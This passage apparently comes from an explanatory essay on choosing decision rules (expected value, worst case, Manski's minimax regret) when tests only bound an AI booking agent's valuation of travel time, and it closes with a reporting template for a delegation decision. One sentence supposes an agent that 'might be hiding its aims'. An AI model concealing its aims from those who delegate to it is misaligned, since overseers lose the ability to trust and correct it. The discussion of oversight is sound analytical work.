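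However, the data don't determine how likely each value in the range is, because every value in it fits the data. Two principals with the same test results could assign different probabilities, and more results of the same kind would never show which of them was right. The errors also don't average out over many trips. If the agent values an hour at $15, it does so on every trip, and a thousand trips at −$10.14 each cost more than $10,000.

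Manski favours a third rule, minimax regret. Regret here means the shortfall from the best decision given the agent's true *v*, not the learning-theory quantity. Allowing the longer flights could fall short by up to $10.14 and ruling them out by up to $9, so ruling them out is narrowly better under this rule. If further tests raised the bottom of the range to $16, allowing them would be better. Under the pure worst-case rule, the decision would change only if the bottom rose to about $23.

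Expected value seems the better rule for routine bookings, provided that caps already rule out any loss the company could not absorb and the answer stays the same under other reasonable probabilities. If the only possibilities were $15 and $40, allowing the longer flights would have the higher expected value as long as the chance of $15 was below 47%. The worst case deserves much more weight when a decision is large or irreversible, or when the agent might be hiding its aims.

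### A reporting template

A short report can give the decision and everything a reader needs to challenge it. For the company in the example, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Average loss per booking, valuing an hour at $40 |
| Sample | 400 short-haul trips picked at random, with the model version, instructions and reasoning setting that the company uses |
| Assumptions | The agent books as it did in the tests; on long-haul trips, its *v* is between $15 and $45 and it adds at most 3.5 hours |
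| Range | $1.80 to $10.55; 95% confidence interval $1.36 to $10.99 |
| Untested uses | Long-haul trips, 10% of bookings; an average loss above $32 on them would make uncapped delegation a mistake |
| Decision | Delegate with added time capped at one hour, and refer longer flights to the traveller |
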